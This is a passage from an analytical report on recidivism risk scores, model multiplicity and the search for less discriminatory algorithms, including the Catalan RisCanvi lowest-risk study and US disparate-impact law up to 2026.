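Accuracy limits how far any search can reduce group disparities, but this limit seldom matters at the accuracy of real risk scores. A perfect predictor labels exactly those who reoffend as high risk, so the gap between groups in high-risk labels equals the difference in their base rates. In ProPublica's comparison of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, that difference is 12 percentage points. An analyst who knew every outcome could close the gap by mislabelling about 296 white defendants as high risk, and would still be right about 95 percent of the 6,150 people. Laufer and colleagues prove the general version of this limit, but a firm whose model is right 65 percent of the time can't use it to show that the model's disparities are unavoidable.

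Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fairer model exists, without any loss of utility, is NP-complete, even for someone who knows the true probability of the outcome for every kind of person. No known method solves every large problem of this type quickly. They add, however, that an efficient algorithm can come as close to the best answer as the user likes, so a firm that missed a clearly better model probably lacked information rather than computing power.

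This is consistent with the fast exact algorithm in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* because the two papers solve different problems. Laufer and colleagues' models give the same label to everyone with the same recorded facts. Switching the label for 22-year-olds with one prior therefore affects both groups at once. The size of the effect differs for every combination of facts, and the analyst must find the right set of switches. In the other paper, labels may depend on group membership, so a switch affects one person in a known group and has only two possible useful effects on the gap. This makes the problem easy, because the analyst can take the switches in each group that reduce accuracy least.

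Simply retraining a model many times raises the question of when to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, give a rule. If u is the smallest gap found after t models, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected gain from training one more is at most

u · [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))].

With a smallest gap of 10 percentage points and δ at 5 percent, the bound is 0.7 points after 100 models and 0.1 points after 1,000. The agency decides in advance what gain would justify training another model and stops searching when the bound falls below that gain. On finite data, the rule also assumes that chance lowers the measured gaps of later record-setting models at least as much as those of earlier ones.

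In experiments on income, employment and mortgage data, the actual gains fell to hundredths of a percentage point per additional model after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten. Hays and colleagues trained about four million models for an estimated $165 in computing. Their training files held only 3,000 records, and a lender with millions of records would pay more and probably gain less. But a county with a file the size of Broward's can hardly claim that retraining is too expensive.

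The certificate covers only the procedure that the agency repeated. If the agency retrained logistic regressions on the same inputs a thousand times, it has good evidence that the next one won't help much, but no evidence about decision trees, better data or different inputs. Lenders have searched for less discriminatory models for longer than most users of risk scores, yet *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, found that their methods vary widely. Two lenders that both report finding no better model may therefore have searched very different sets of models.

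### Gains on one measure that cost another

A smaller gap does not necessarily help anyone. In the example with 1,000 defendants, the agency could close the 20-point gap by relabelling 100 white defendants as high risk and leaving every Black defendant's label unchanged. By this measure, the disparity would disappear, but no Black defendant would be better off and many white defendants would be worse off.

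Even the balanced solution, the less harmful option, introduces new errors. When the agency relabels 50 Black defendants low risk, it should expect to correct the labels of 24 who would not have reoffended and to miss 26 who would. When it relabels 50 white defendants high risk, it should expect to catch 24 who would have reoffended and to wrongly label 26 who would not.

Laufer and colleagues prove a similar result for lending. A model can narrow the gap between groups and serve the lender just as well while leaving borrowers worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group. This can happen because a loan that a borrower can't repay harms the borrower as well as the lender. Laufer and colleagues recommend making the interests of the people affected a further condition of the search.

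Searching for such a model doesn't require an exact value for each kind of mistake. Laufer and colleagues write utility as TP − λFP, where TP and FP are the shares of all people whom the model rightly and wrongly labels positive. For a risk score, λ is the number of correctly identified reoffenders needed to make up for one wrongful high-risk label. If officials agree only that λ lies between 1 and 3, they need to check only those two values. Because utility changes linearly with λ, a new model that does at least as well as the current one at both values also does at least as well everywhere between them. An agency can also require that no group's false positive rate rises, which would rule out closing the gap just by wrongly labelling more white defendants high-risk.

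None of these conditions helps if accuracy is measured badly. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), which favours such searches, warns that defining an alternative by equal accuracy assumes that accuracy is a stable and reliable measure. It also argues that finding a fairer version of an algorithm should not justify using one that should not be used at all.

### Race in the search and race in the score

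Every search described here requires the race, or other sensitive attribute, of the people in the past records, because nobody can measure a gap between groups without it. The searches differ in whether the finished score requires it too. Coston and colleagues used race to choose the weights, but their models predict from age and prior offences alone. Laufer and colleagues used the sensitive attribute only to choose among models they had already trained. In both cases, an official can score a new defendant without knowing their race.

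The fairest models in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* amount to a separate cutoff for each group. In the example with 1,000 defendants, the cutoff would be 54 percent for Black defendants and 46 percent for white ones. A Black defendant with an estimated risk of 53 percent would be labeled low risk, and a white defendant with an estimated risk of 47 percent would be labeled high risk. Race would be the only reason the defendant with the lower estimate got the worse label. A single formula that ignores race gives two people with the same record the same label. This distinction may also matter in law, where scholars disagree about how far a developer may use a protected characteristic to reduce disparities.

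Keeping race out of the score limits how far the search can reduce the gap between groups, but not always by much. In the example with two inputs, the best model within a 1 percent tolerance hardly used race. Excluding race leaves the gap at 0.42, with a weight on priors of 0.348, down from 0.400 in the most accurate model without race. At a tolerance of about 11 percent, a model that uses race can remove the gap, while the best one without race still has a gap of about 0.13.

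A score without race as an input can also reduce the gap through proxies. If people in one neighbourhood are mostly Black, a search may lower the weight on any trait common there, whether or not it has much to do with reoffending. White residents of that neighbourhood would then get lower scores and Black residents of other neighbourhoods would not. An agency can check whether the new model relies more on suspected proxies than the old one does by scrambling those proxies together in both models.

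## Settling the cases on which the models disagree

A search for a fairer model can end with several models that are about equally accurate and have similar disparities but label some people differently. The agency then needs a rule for deciding those people's cases. It can keep one model, take the majority label, pick a model at random, correct the models until their predictions match, refer the case to a person, or use the lowest risk any model assigns.

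The ten invented defendants from the discussion of ambiguity show how these rules differ. Each of the three models misclassifies three of the ten, and all three give the same prediction for only four people. The table leaves out correcting the models because that requires probabilities, and the example has only labels.

| Rule | Reoffenders labelled low risk | Others labelled high risk |
|---|---|---|
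| Keep Model 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 1 |
| Draw a model at random for each person | 1.7 on average | 1.3 on average |
| Lowest risk that any model gives | 3 | 0 |
| Refer the six disputed cases | 0, plus any the reviewer misses | 0, plus any the reviewer wrongly flags |

The first four rules each make three mistakes, but not about the same people. Error counts in real data won't match so exactly, but an agency may still be unable to choose a rule by accuracy.

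### Keeping one model or combining several

The usual practice is to keep one model. Officials can explain a single formula, and two people with the same record always get the same label. But this consistency doesn't help a defendant whom the chosen model rates high risk and an equally accurate model would have rated low risk.

Combining models, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities, cancels out some of the random variation that comes from training. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have long recommended this to make predictions more stable, but the gain in accuracy can be negligible. Haghighat and colleagues compared several rules on the COMPAS data, using 25 good models of various kinds. Compared with averaging, a majority vote was 0.1 percent more accurate and the best single model 0.4 percent more accurate. An agency that combined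 these models would lose a readable formula without gaining accuracy.

A vote can also hide the models' disagreement. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, warn that this makes an algorithm harder to challenge. To avoid the problem, an agency can report both the label and how the models split.

When only a few models vote, chance still affects the result. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) points out that two small collections of models from the same training procedure can reach different verdicts on the same person. Suppose 60 percent of all good models rate a defendant high risk. A majority of three randomly drawn models will do so 65 percent of the time, a majority of 25 models 85 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 models 98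 percent of the time. But if the good models split evenly, which is when the label is most arbitrary, a majority vote among any odd number of them is equally likely to go either way.

### Drawing a model at random

An agency can pick one model at random and use it for everybody, or pick again at random for each person. Picking once has the same effects as keeping one model, except that nobody could have chosen the model to get the result they wanted. If the agency picks again for each person, a defendant whom 30 percent of the models rate low risk has a 30 percent chance of that label.

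Drawing a model at random for each person doesn't improve accuracy, because the expected accuracy is the average of the models' accuracies. In Haghighat and colleagues' COMPAS comparison, this rule was 3.3 percent less accurate than averaging the models' probabilities. Black and colleagues think random draws can suit low-stakes decisions that recur, because a person's good and bad luck can then even out. A prisoner applying for parole gets few draws, and the stakes of each are high.

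Random draws are also unpopular. Meyer and colleagues surveyed 358 American adults online and assigned each participant one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumours, selecting taxpayers for audit or choosing passengers for a free upgrade. They explained that two equally good AI systems sometimes disagreed, then repeatedly asked participants to choose between two ways of settling the disagreement. The table shows how often participants chose each option when it was offered.

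| Way of settling the disagreement | Chosen |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
| Train a more complex model | about 60% |
| Give the person the good outcome | about 58% |
| Keep the original model's decision | about 42% |
| Give the person the bad outcome | about 33% |
| Choose at random | 28% |

Before they saw these options, participants answered an open question about what to do. Of the 358, 244 proposed a human decision and only ten proposed chance, five of those for the airline upgrade. Meyer and colleagues note that, for somebody the system judges only once, a random choice is mathematically no different from the decision of a model whose workings the person doesn't know. Participants still preferred the model, perhaps because they value predictability or want somebody to be accountable.

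The survey is only indirect evidence about courts, because none of the tasks involved a decision by a court, jail or parole board. Meyer and colleagues told participants that each system agreed with human experts most of the time. This made the experts the standard of correctness and probably increased support for letting them decide. Giving people the good outcome was less popular for punishments than for rewards, and a high risk score usually leads to something closer to a punishment. A survey cannot show that a lottery is unfair, but this one suggests that an agency using a lottery would have trouble defending it in public.

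### Correcting two models until they agree

The rules so far do not change the models. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) argue that two models that differ substantially can always be improved, because their disagreement shows where to look for a mistake.

Suppose two models estimate the risk of rearrest for 1,000 people. For 200 of them, Model A's estimates are much higher, averaging 60 percent compared with Model B's 30. Nobody can observe one person's risk, but an analyst can count how many of the 200 were later rearrested. If the count is 80, or 40 percent, Model A was 20 points too high on average and Model B 10 points too low.

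The analyst lowers Model A's estimates for these 200 people by 20 points. This reduces the model's mean squared error by the group's share of the population times the square of the correction, or 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. The analyst then looks for another large group on which the models still differ in one direction, corrects whichever model is further from the truth, and repeats. Every correction reduces a model's error by at least a minimum amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process must end. When it does, the two models nearly agree about almost everyone.

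This doesn't contradict the evidence that many equally good models exist, because that evidence comes from searches within one kind of model, such as points systems. A corrected model is the original formula plus a list of adjustments for particular groups, so it may no longer be a points system. Haghighat and colleagues suggest fitting a simple model to the corrected predictions. That would restore a readable formula, but several simple models might fit the predictions equally well, in which case the agency would have to choose again.

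Roth and colleagues stress that their method guarantees agreement but not truth. Two forecasters who both predict a 50 percent chance of rain every day agree perfectly, even if someone with better information could predict which days would be wet. The method also requires both sides to accept the same records, so the corrected models will reproduce any bias in arrests.

*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports the first tests of the procedure, on five datasets including COMPAS. The researchers ran it 4,517 times on pairs of similarly accurate models whose estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points for at least 5 percent of people. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit was in the hundreds or thousands, and in nearly all cases no differences of that size remained. But this standard is lenient,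 because estimates of 41 and 59 percent count as agreement even though they produce opposite labels at a cutoff of 50 percent. The paper cites a later extension that also makes the models agree on the decision.

An agency with more than two models has to reconcile them one pair at a time, and the order affects the result. On the COMPAS data, changing the order sometimes changed the remaining ambiguity by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agency would therefore still be making an arbitrary choice, though the choice of order is less obvious than the choice of model.

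Behzad and colleagues also argue that the method protects against bad models. They replaced good models with random predictors, a few at a time. Two or three replacements were enough to spoil a majority vote, while sequential reconciliation kept producing better predictions until no good model was left. Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker than this result. It ensures only that the final squared error exceeds the better model's by at most 4ε + 3α, where ε is the difference in estimates that counts as disagreement and α is the smallest share of people worth correcting. With their settings of ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, this limit is 0.95, on a scale where the worst possible error is 1. A related guarantee for minority groups applies only to groups whose share of the population is at least the square root of that limit, or 97 percent.

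In 2026 Haghighat and colleagues published a more practical version. It starts with the two models that differ most and uses records kept out of training to find which is less accurate for the people they disagree about. It then shifts that model's estimates partly towards the recorded outcomes and partly towards the average of all the models, and keeps the change only if the error falls. On the COMPAS data, this reduced differences of more than five percentage points between models by 99.8 percent. The result was 0.7 percent less accurate than averaging the original models.

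The proposed method also includes a preparatory step that is hard to justify for recidivism. If the models together give a person a low risk and the record shows a rearrest, the method treats the record as an outlier and reverses it before retraining. This makes sense for a mislabelled photograph. But if 100 people each have a 10 percent risk of rearrest, police will rearrest about ten of them, and those ten records are correct. Reversing them makes the models more alike by hiding how unpredictable rearrest is.

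Agreement between models can mislead a court in a similar way. If two models put a defendant's risk at 35 and 65 percent and the corrected models both put it at 50, the estimate may be better. But labeling the defendant high or low risk is still as likely to be wrong as right. A judge who is told only that the models agree would not know this.

### Referring the case to a person

The models will still disagree about some people after reconciliation. Roth and colleagues imagine one such person, Kasey, who has little reason to care that the models agree about 99 percent of other people. They suggest that an agency can send these cases to a panel of experts because there are few of them.

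An agency can also leave the models uncorrected and withhold a label whenever too many of them disagree. Cooper and colleagues built such a system, and Lockfisch and colleagues recommend one for medicine. The number of cases left without a label depends on the task. In Lockfisch and colleagues' tests, at least two of 50 models disagreed on anywhere from 1.2 to 50 percent of medical images. Marx and colleagues found that 44 percent of people in the Broward data could get a different label from some equally accurate linear model. Withholding a label from all of them would defeat much of the purpose of having a score.

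Banerjee and colleagues point out that a referral system can fail by referring a case that the models had right, which wastes a reviewer's time, or by letting a wrong prediction through. Their test for referral combines how close the models' average estimate is to the cutoff with how much each model's estimate changes when the input changes slightly. In experiments with language models, using several models instead of one let far fewer errors through and required only moderately more referrals.

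Those results assume that the reviewer is always right, which nobody can assume about predictions of crime. Suppose the models agree about 700 of 1,000 defendants and are wrong about 200 of them. They disagree about the other 300, and the majority label is wrong for 140. If the agency refers those 300, 160 referrals are unnecessary because the majority label was already right, and the 200 mistakes on which the models agree never reach a reviewer. If the reviewer is right about 60 percent of the referred cases, 120 of the 300 decisions are still wrong, so the reviews prevent only 20 errors.

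Any rule that relies on disagreement between models can miss mistakes on which the models agree, as with the 200 unnoticed mistakes. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all or nearly all of their models misclassified, and attribute this to a bias that the models share. Risk scores fitted to the same arrest records can also share a bias. Withholding labels from some people can also widen group disparities among those who still get one, as happened with logistic regression in Cooper and colleagues' COMPAS data.

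The agency must also decide what happens while a case has no label. Meyer and colleagues note that when a lender's model abstains, the applicant often gets no loan. If a jail holds everyone without a low-risk score, abstaining has the same effect as a high-risk label.

### The lowest-risk rule in Catalonia

Roth and colleagues also suggest using the most favourable of the competing predictions for Kasey. Singh and Castillo propose the same rule for RisCanvi, the risk score used in Catalan prisons, and test it on records of real releases.

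RisCanvi already had known problems. According to Singh and Castillo, a 2024 audit by the firm Dribia found that RisCanvi missed many people who reoffended and that its false positive rates differed considerably between Spanish nationals and foreigners. The audit recommended replacing it with CatBoost, the method that combines many decision trees. Staff are supposed to reassess every prisoner every six months, but the gaps are often longer, and complete assessments are reliably available only near the end of a prisoner's sentence. Singh and Castillo also cite press reports that prosecutors have used high RisCanvi scores to oppose parole even after prison staff had lowered the scores and given reasons.

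The study covers 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi's own training data. For each release, the researchers took the 43 inputs from the prisoner's last assessment, usually six to nine months earlier. They used their own rules to identify returns to prison for a new crime, and checked the resulting labels against official ones for every release from 2010 to 2015. By this measure, 39 percent of the people released were recidivists. The rate was 50 percent for people under 30 and 36 percent for older people. It was 42 percent for foreigners and 37 percent for nationals.

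The researchers trained the models on 8,177 releases from 2010 to 2014 and on only the 1,958 known recidivists from the 2015 to 2018 releases. They tested the models on all 1,881 people released in 2019.

The researchers' scoring models add up whole-number points and classify a person as high risk if the total is above a cutoff. A higher value on any input is worse, and no weight can be negative, so progress in rehabilitation never raises a score. From ten starting points, the researchers searched for accurate such models with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They kept every model whose largest gap was within 5 percent of the best model's. With a tolerance of one percentage point of balanced loss, this left 78 models.

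The lowest-risk rule gives each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, so a prisoner is labelled low risk if even one model rates them that way. Singh and Castillo base this on *favor rei*, the legal principle of resolving doubt in favour of the accused. The forecast that Spanish law requires is explicitly a "probability judgment", so some doubt is inevitable, and prisoners can hardly challenge a hidden formula themselves. The rule automatically gives them the result they would have got by successfully objecting on the basis of another model in the pool. Unlike a vote, it also gives staff a single readable formula for each case, although different prisoners may get different formulas.

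### How much the 78 models agree

The models' weights differ considerably, but two models drawn at random agree, on average, on the labels of 91 percent of people in the test set. All 78 models agree on the labels of nearly 70 percent.

Singh and Castillo conclude that the choice of model has a limited effect on individual predictions. The 91 percent figure is an average self-consistency, so it isn't comparable with Marx and colleagues' finding that 44 percent of people in Broward had an ambiguous label. The comparable figure is the roughly 30 percent of people released, about 560 of 1,881, whose label depends on which of the 78 models the prison uses. That is lower than in Broward, but it is still nearly a third.

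To judge whether 91 percent is high, the researchers calculated the lowest agreement that models with a given error rate could have. Two models disagree about a person only when exactly one of them is wrong, so disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people. In the example with ten defendants, three models make nine mistakes in all. If each mistake concerned a different person, pairs of models would agree on 40 percent of the defendants on average. Some of the mistakes concern the same people, so the actual figure is 60 percent.

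For K models that are wrong about an average share L of people, each person gets a wrong label from μ = KL models on average. If δ is the fractional part of μ, the average agreement is at least

1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

The bound is correct, and a set of models can have agreement exactly that low, but for recidivism it is easy to exceed. If each of the 78 models misclassifies 35 percent of people, as the researchers' first scoring models did, the guaranteed agreement is about 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for models that assign labels by coin toss. Any models fitted to the same records will probably agree much more often than that, so exceeding the bound doesn't show that arbitrariness is low.

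The same error rate shows that unanimous labels can be wrong. If each model mislabels 35 percent of people and the models disagree about only 30 percent, at least 5 percent of people must get the wrong label from all 78. The true share is probably much higher, because each model is unlikely to mislabel everyone in dispute. Neither the lowest-risk rule nor a referral based on disagreement would help these people.

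### What the rule changes

The table compares the lowest-risk rule with RisCanvi, CatBoost and the researchers' single scoring models, which they chose for accuracy before searching for smaller disparities. The figures for CatBoost and the single models are averages over ten runs. The last row follows from the error rates and the share of recidivists in the test group, which was 29 percent.

| People released in 2019 | RisCanvi | CatBoost | Single scoring model | Lowest-risk rule |
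|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.7% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Plain accuracy | 71.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 12.1% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 46.6% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Largest gap in false positive rates (points) | 7.5 | 11.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest gap in false negative rates (points) | 15.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Labelled high risk | about 8% | about 59% | about 55% | about 40% |

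The lowest-risk rule is more lenient than the other new models but stricter than RisCanvi. It is also much better than RisCanvi at telling recidivists from others. Among 1,000 people released, it would miss about 154 fewer recidivists than RisCanvi and wrongly flag about 160 more people who stay out of prison. A prison that adopted it would label roughly five times as many prisoners high risk as RisCanvi does.

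Compared with a single scoring model, it would wrongly flag about 108 fewer people per 1,000 and miss about 41 more recidivists. An agency should therefore prefer the single model if it considers a missed recidivist more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrongful high-risk label. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this harm to public safety but argue that, in punitive decisions, the institution should resolve doubt in the person's favor.

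Luck may partly explain why the groups' false positive rates were nearly equal. Under the lowest-risk rule, the largest gap was 14.2 points in the training records and 0.5 points in the test set. Women made up less than 4 percent of all releases. If their share was the same in 2019, the test set contained about 70 women, and perhaps 40 of them stayed out of prison. The false positive rate for a group of 40 can easily be off by seven points in either direction.

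The composition of the pool also limits what the study can show. Singh and Castillo suggest that the models may agree partly because they were required to have small disparities and weights that reward progress. The solver also stopped early, and a longer or different search might have found accurate models that disagree more, so 30 percent is better read as a minimum for this kind of model. Singh and Castillo leave it to later work to determine whether a fair and accurate model outside the pool could change a given prisoner's label.

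The rule's results depend on how many models the agency includes. Adding a model can turn a high-risk label into a low-risk one but never the reverse. With a large enough pool, the rule would rate as low risk everyone whom any accurate model rates as low risk, which in Broward could be a large share of defendants. An agency could make the score more lenient by adding models, or as strict as a single model by removing all but one, so it would have to choose the pool before scoring anyone.

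Using the lowest score is also harder than using the lowest label. The models have different weights, so a score of 40 may mean different things in different models. A prison that wanted to report a number, or RisCanvi's three levels, would first have to put the scores on a common scale.

The rule preserves the guarantee that progress never raises a score, as long as the pool of models stays the same. If no model's score rises when a prisoner improves, the lowest score can't rise either. But Singh and Castillo warn that an updated pool may give less weight to what the prisoner has improved, so the next assessment may not reflect the progress. They did not test how prison staff would use the new scores.

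### Whether a higher threshold would do as well

An agency could also reduce wrongful high-risk labels by keeping one model and raising its cutoff. This would be much simpler and might have nearly the same effect, because the 78 models disagree mainly about people close to the cutoff. Both the lowest-risk rule and a higher cutoff would move many of those people from high to low risk.

The study's figures suggest that much of the rule's success comes from this shift. On the training records, the single scoring models had a higher balanced accuracy than the lowest-risk rule, 75.8 percent against 73.6. The rule did better only on the 2019 releases, where the single models' false positive rate rose from 26 to 43 percent. They were flagging too many people, and any rule that flagged fewer might have helped. Singh and Castillo similarly explain that most people don't reoffend and that the training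 data leave out recent releases who were staying out of prison. Even on the 2019 releases, the rule's advantage in balanced accuracy was only 0.6 points, no more than the typical variation between the single models' ten runs.

In Singh and Castillo's comparison, their rule has better balanced accuracy than combining the models, drawing one at random or using the highest risk. They do not compare it with a single model that has a higher cutoff. To do so, they could raise one model's cutoff until it wrongly flags about 28 percent of non-recidivists, then measure the share of recidivists it misses. If it misses about 31 percent, the other 77 models add nothing to accuracy. They would need to set the cutoff on one group of releases and make the comparison on another, so that the cutoff isn't fitted to the test data.

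If the two approaches proved equally accurate, the case for the lowest-risk rule would rest on fairness to individuals. A higher threshold reduces the number of people labelled high risk, but some of those who remain could still get a low-risk label from another model that is just as accurate and equally strict. Under the lowest-risk rule, no model in the pool gives anyone in the high-risk group a low-risk label. That assurance covers only the models the search found, and a prison would have to decide whether it justifies maintaining 78 formulas instead of one.

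## What the law asks of those who choose a model

A choice between equally accurate models can also have legal consequences. American discrimination law has long included the concept of a "less discriminatory alternative", which resembles the fairer model an agency might find by searching. But it mainly protects workers, tenants and borrowers, and federal agencies abandoned much of it in 2025 and 2026. Criminal courts follow other rules, which let judges consider, within limits, a score whose method is secret. The EU will regulate reoffending scores under its AI Act, though the main duties do not apply until December 2027.

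### Disparate impact in three steps

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is roughly intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer's education and testing requirements had kept Black workers out of better jobs.

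*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes how a disparate impact case proceeds. The plaintiff first shows that a practice has a disparate impact. The defendant must then justify the practice, for instance by showing that a hiring test measures abilities the job requires. Even if the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less disparate impact.

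Suppose this doctrine applied to Broward County's use of COMPAS. A plaintiff could first show that the false positive rate was about 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. The county could answer that the scores predict rearrest. The plaintiff could then present one of Coston and colleagues' models, which used only age and prior offences, were about as accurate as COMPAS and had smaller racial gaps.

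Model multiplicity makes it much easier to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Courts reject hypothetical alternatives and expect evidence that the proposed one would reduce the disparity. In a dispute over where to build housing, the effect of choosing a different site is hard to measure, but an analyst can run two models on the same records and count the errors in each group.

Courts disagree about how well the alternative must perform. Some require it to be "equally effective", while others accept one that is "comparably effective". The Supreme Court adopted the stricter wording in 1989. Congress responded in 1991 by restoring employment law as it stood the day before that decision, without explaining what that law was. Black and colleagues think comparable performance should be enough. They cite a federal housing regulator's example of a lending model in which one input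 lowers Black applicants' acceptance rates but barely improves predictions. The regulator would treat keeping that input as a violation.

The law does not specify how large a difference in accuracy to tolerate when choosing between models. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) argues that a purely quantitative definition cannot work and that courts must also judge what is reasonable. A strict rule of equal accuracy would also be hard to apply, because a test on 1,000 people often cannot show which of two models is more accurate.

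### The argument for a duty to search

Plaintiffs usually have to prove that an alternative exists, but they are badly placed to find one. They need the model, its training data, a record of how the developer built it, and the money and expertise to search. Developers already have all of this and routinely compare candidate models.

Black and colleagues argue that a defendant should have to show, as part of its justification, that before using its model it made a reasonable search for an equally effective one with less disparate impact. The statutes and regulations describe that justification in terms of need or necessity, and a defendant did not need the model it chose if a modest search would have found such an alternative.

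Black and colleagues' proposal has some support in older law. In 1971 a federal appeals court required employers to show that no acceptable alternative had a smaller racial impact. Under federal guidelines from 1978, employers who validate a hiring test should make a reasonable effort to learn of alternatives. But in 1975 the Supreme Court made plaintiffs responsible for proving that an alternative existed. The housing department did the same in 2013, partly so that defendants would not have to prove that none existed. Black and colleagues answer that, with predictive models, fairer alternatives almost always exist, so the useful question is how much effort a developer should spend looking. They acknowledge that no court had yet decided whether developers have a duty to look.

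In a 2019 article, Scherer, King and Mrkonich used multiplicity to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They thought it unfair to hold an employer liable for missing the least discriminatory model, since nobody can be sure of finding it. An employer should be liable for past harm, they argued, only if it had considered the better model and rejected it. But this rule would give employers a reason not to look. Black and colleagues would excuse an employer that searched reasonably and found nothing, while still allowing a plaintiff to propose an alternative later. Requiring a search is easier to defend than requiring it to succeed, because a developer with few records may be unable to identify a fairer model even if one exists.

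Black and colleagues limit their proposal to employment, housing and credit and do not address criminal justice. They argue that firms should stop using tenant-screening systems built on criminal, eviction and credit records shaped by discrimination, rather than look for a fairer version. Someone who believes biased policing largely determines arrest records could make the same argument against a score that predicts arrests.

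### Whether choosing for racial effects is itself discrimination

A developer who chooses a model because it narrows a racial gap has taken race into account. Critics argue that this may be unlawful discrimination. The objection matters especially for a county, because the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds governments directly. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the classification serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly tailored to it.

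The critics rely on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because almost everyone who would have been promoted was white. The Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had done well. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court struck down admissions policies under which an applicant's race could determine the outcome.

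Black and colleagues reply that the firefighters had already studied for and taken the exam, and that the Court seemed to approve of designing a fairer exam in advance. Nobody has a comparable claim to a model that is not yet in use. The Harvard case concerned decisions about individual applicants, whereas a developer can compare the racial effects of several models, none of which uses race to score people. Black and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Sonja Starr, who argues that the Harvard decision restricts racial means but does not forbid governments from trying to reduce a racial disparity by race-neutral means.

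This defence works best for methods like Coston and colleagues', which use race to help select the model but not as an input to the finished score. It does not cover setting a separate cutoff for each race, and Black and colleagues acknowledge that some techniques are borderline cases.

The remaining dispute is whether aiming to narrow a racial gap is legally suspect even when the method is race-neutral. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court considered a similar question and upheld a selective public school's race-neutral admissions policy, although the board had wanted a more diverse student body. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2024. The appeals court's ruling helps an agency that wants to search for a fairer model, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on such searches.

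### The federal retreat in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has adopted the critics' position. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The most important result for criminal justice concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including many police departments, jails and courts. Since 1966, Justice Department regulations had also barred recipients of the department's funding from using "criteria or methods of administration" with discriminatory effects.

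The Department of Justice (2025) repealed that provision and related ones on 10 December 2025, with immediate effect. It argues that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that the threat of liability pushes agencies to monitor racial outcomes and then even them out by treating groups differently, which the Equal Protection Clause forbids. The second argument depends on agencies responding this way, but they could instead choose a model that has more even outcomes and does not use race.

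Even before the repeal, defendants could not sue under these regulations, because the Supreme Court had held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals had no right to do so. The department itself could have acted against a federally funded agency over a score's unjustified racial effects, but it now says that it will not.

Defendants can still allege intentional discrimination, but a statistical disparity alone does not prove it. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a death sentence despite a study showing large racial disparities in Georgia's capital cases, because the prisoner had not proved that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. Evidence that a county knowingly rejected an equally accurate score with smaller racial disparities might support a claim of intent, but would probably not be enough by itself.

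Lending law has changed too. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and had recognised disparate impact for decades. The rule takes effect on 21 July, and the CFPB (2026) presents it as a clarification of what the statute requires. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it remains unclear whether courts will agree. Lower courts had consistently accepted disparate-impact claims under the statute, but the Supreme Court had never squarely decided the question.

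Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and three other plaintiffs, including two fair-lending consultancies, filed the first in Washington on 27 May, claiming that the rule is arbitrary and exceeds the CFPB's authority (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The litigation was still under way at that point (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

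In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). But federal agencies cannot abolish the doctrine everywhere on their own, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it applies under the Fair Housing Act. Private plaintiffs can therefore still bring employment and housing cases.

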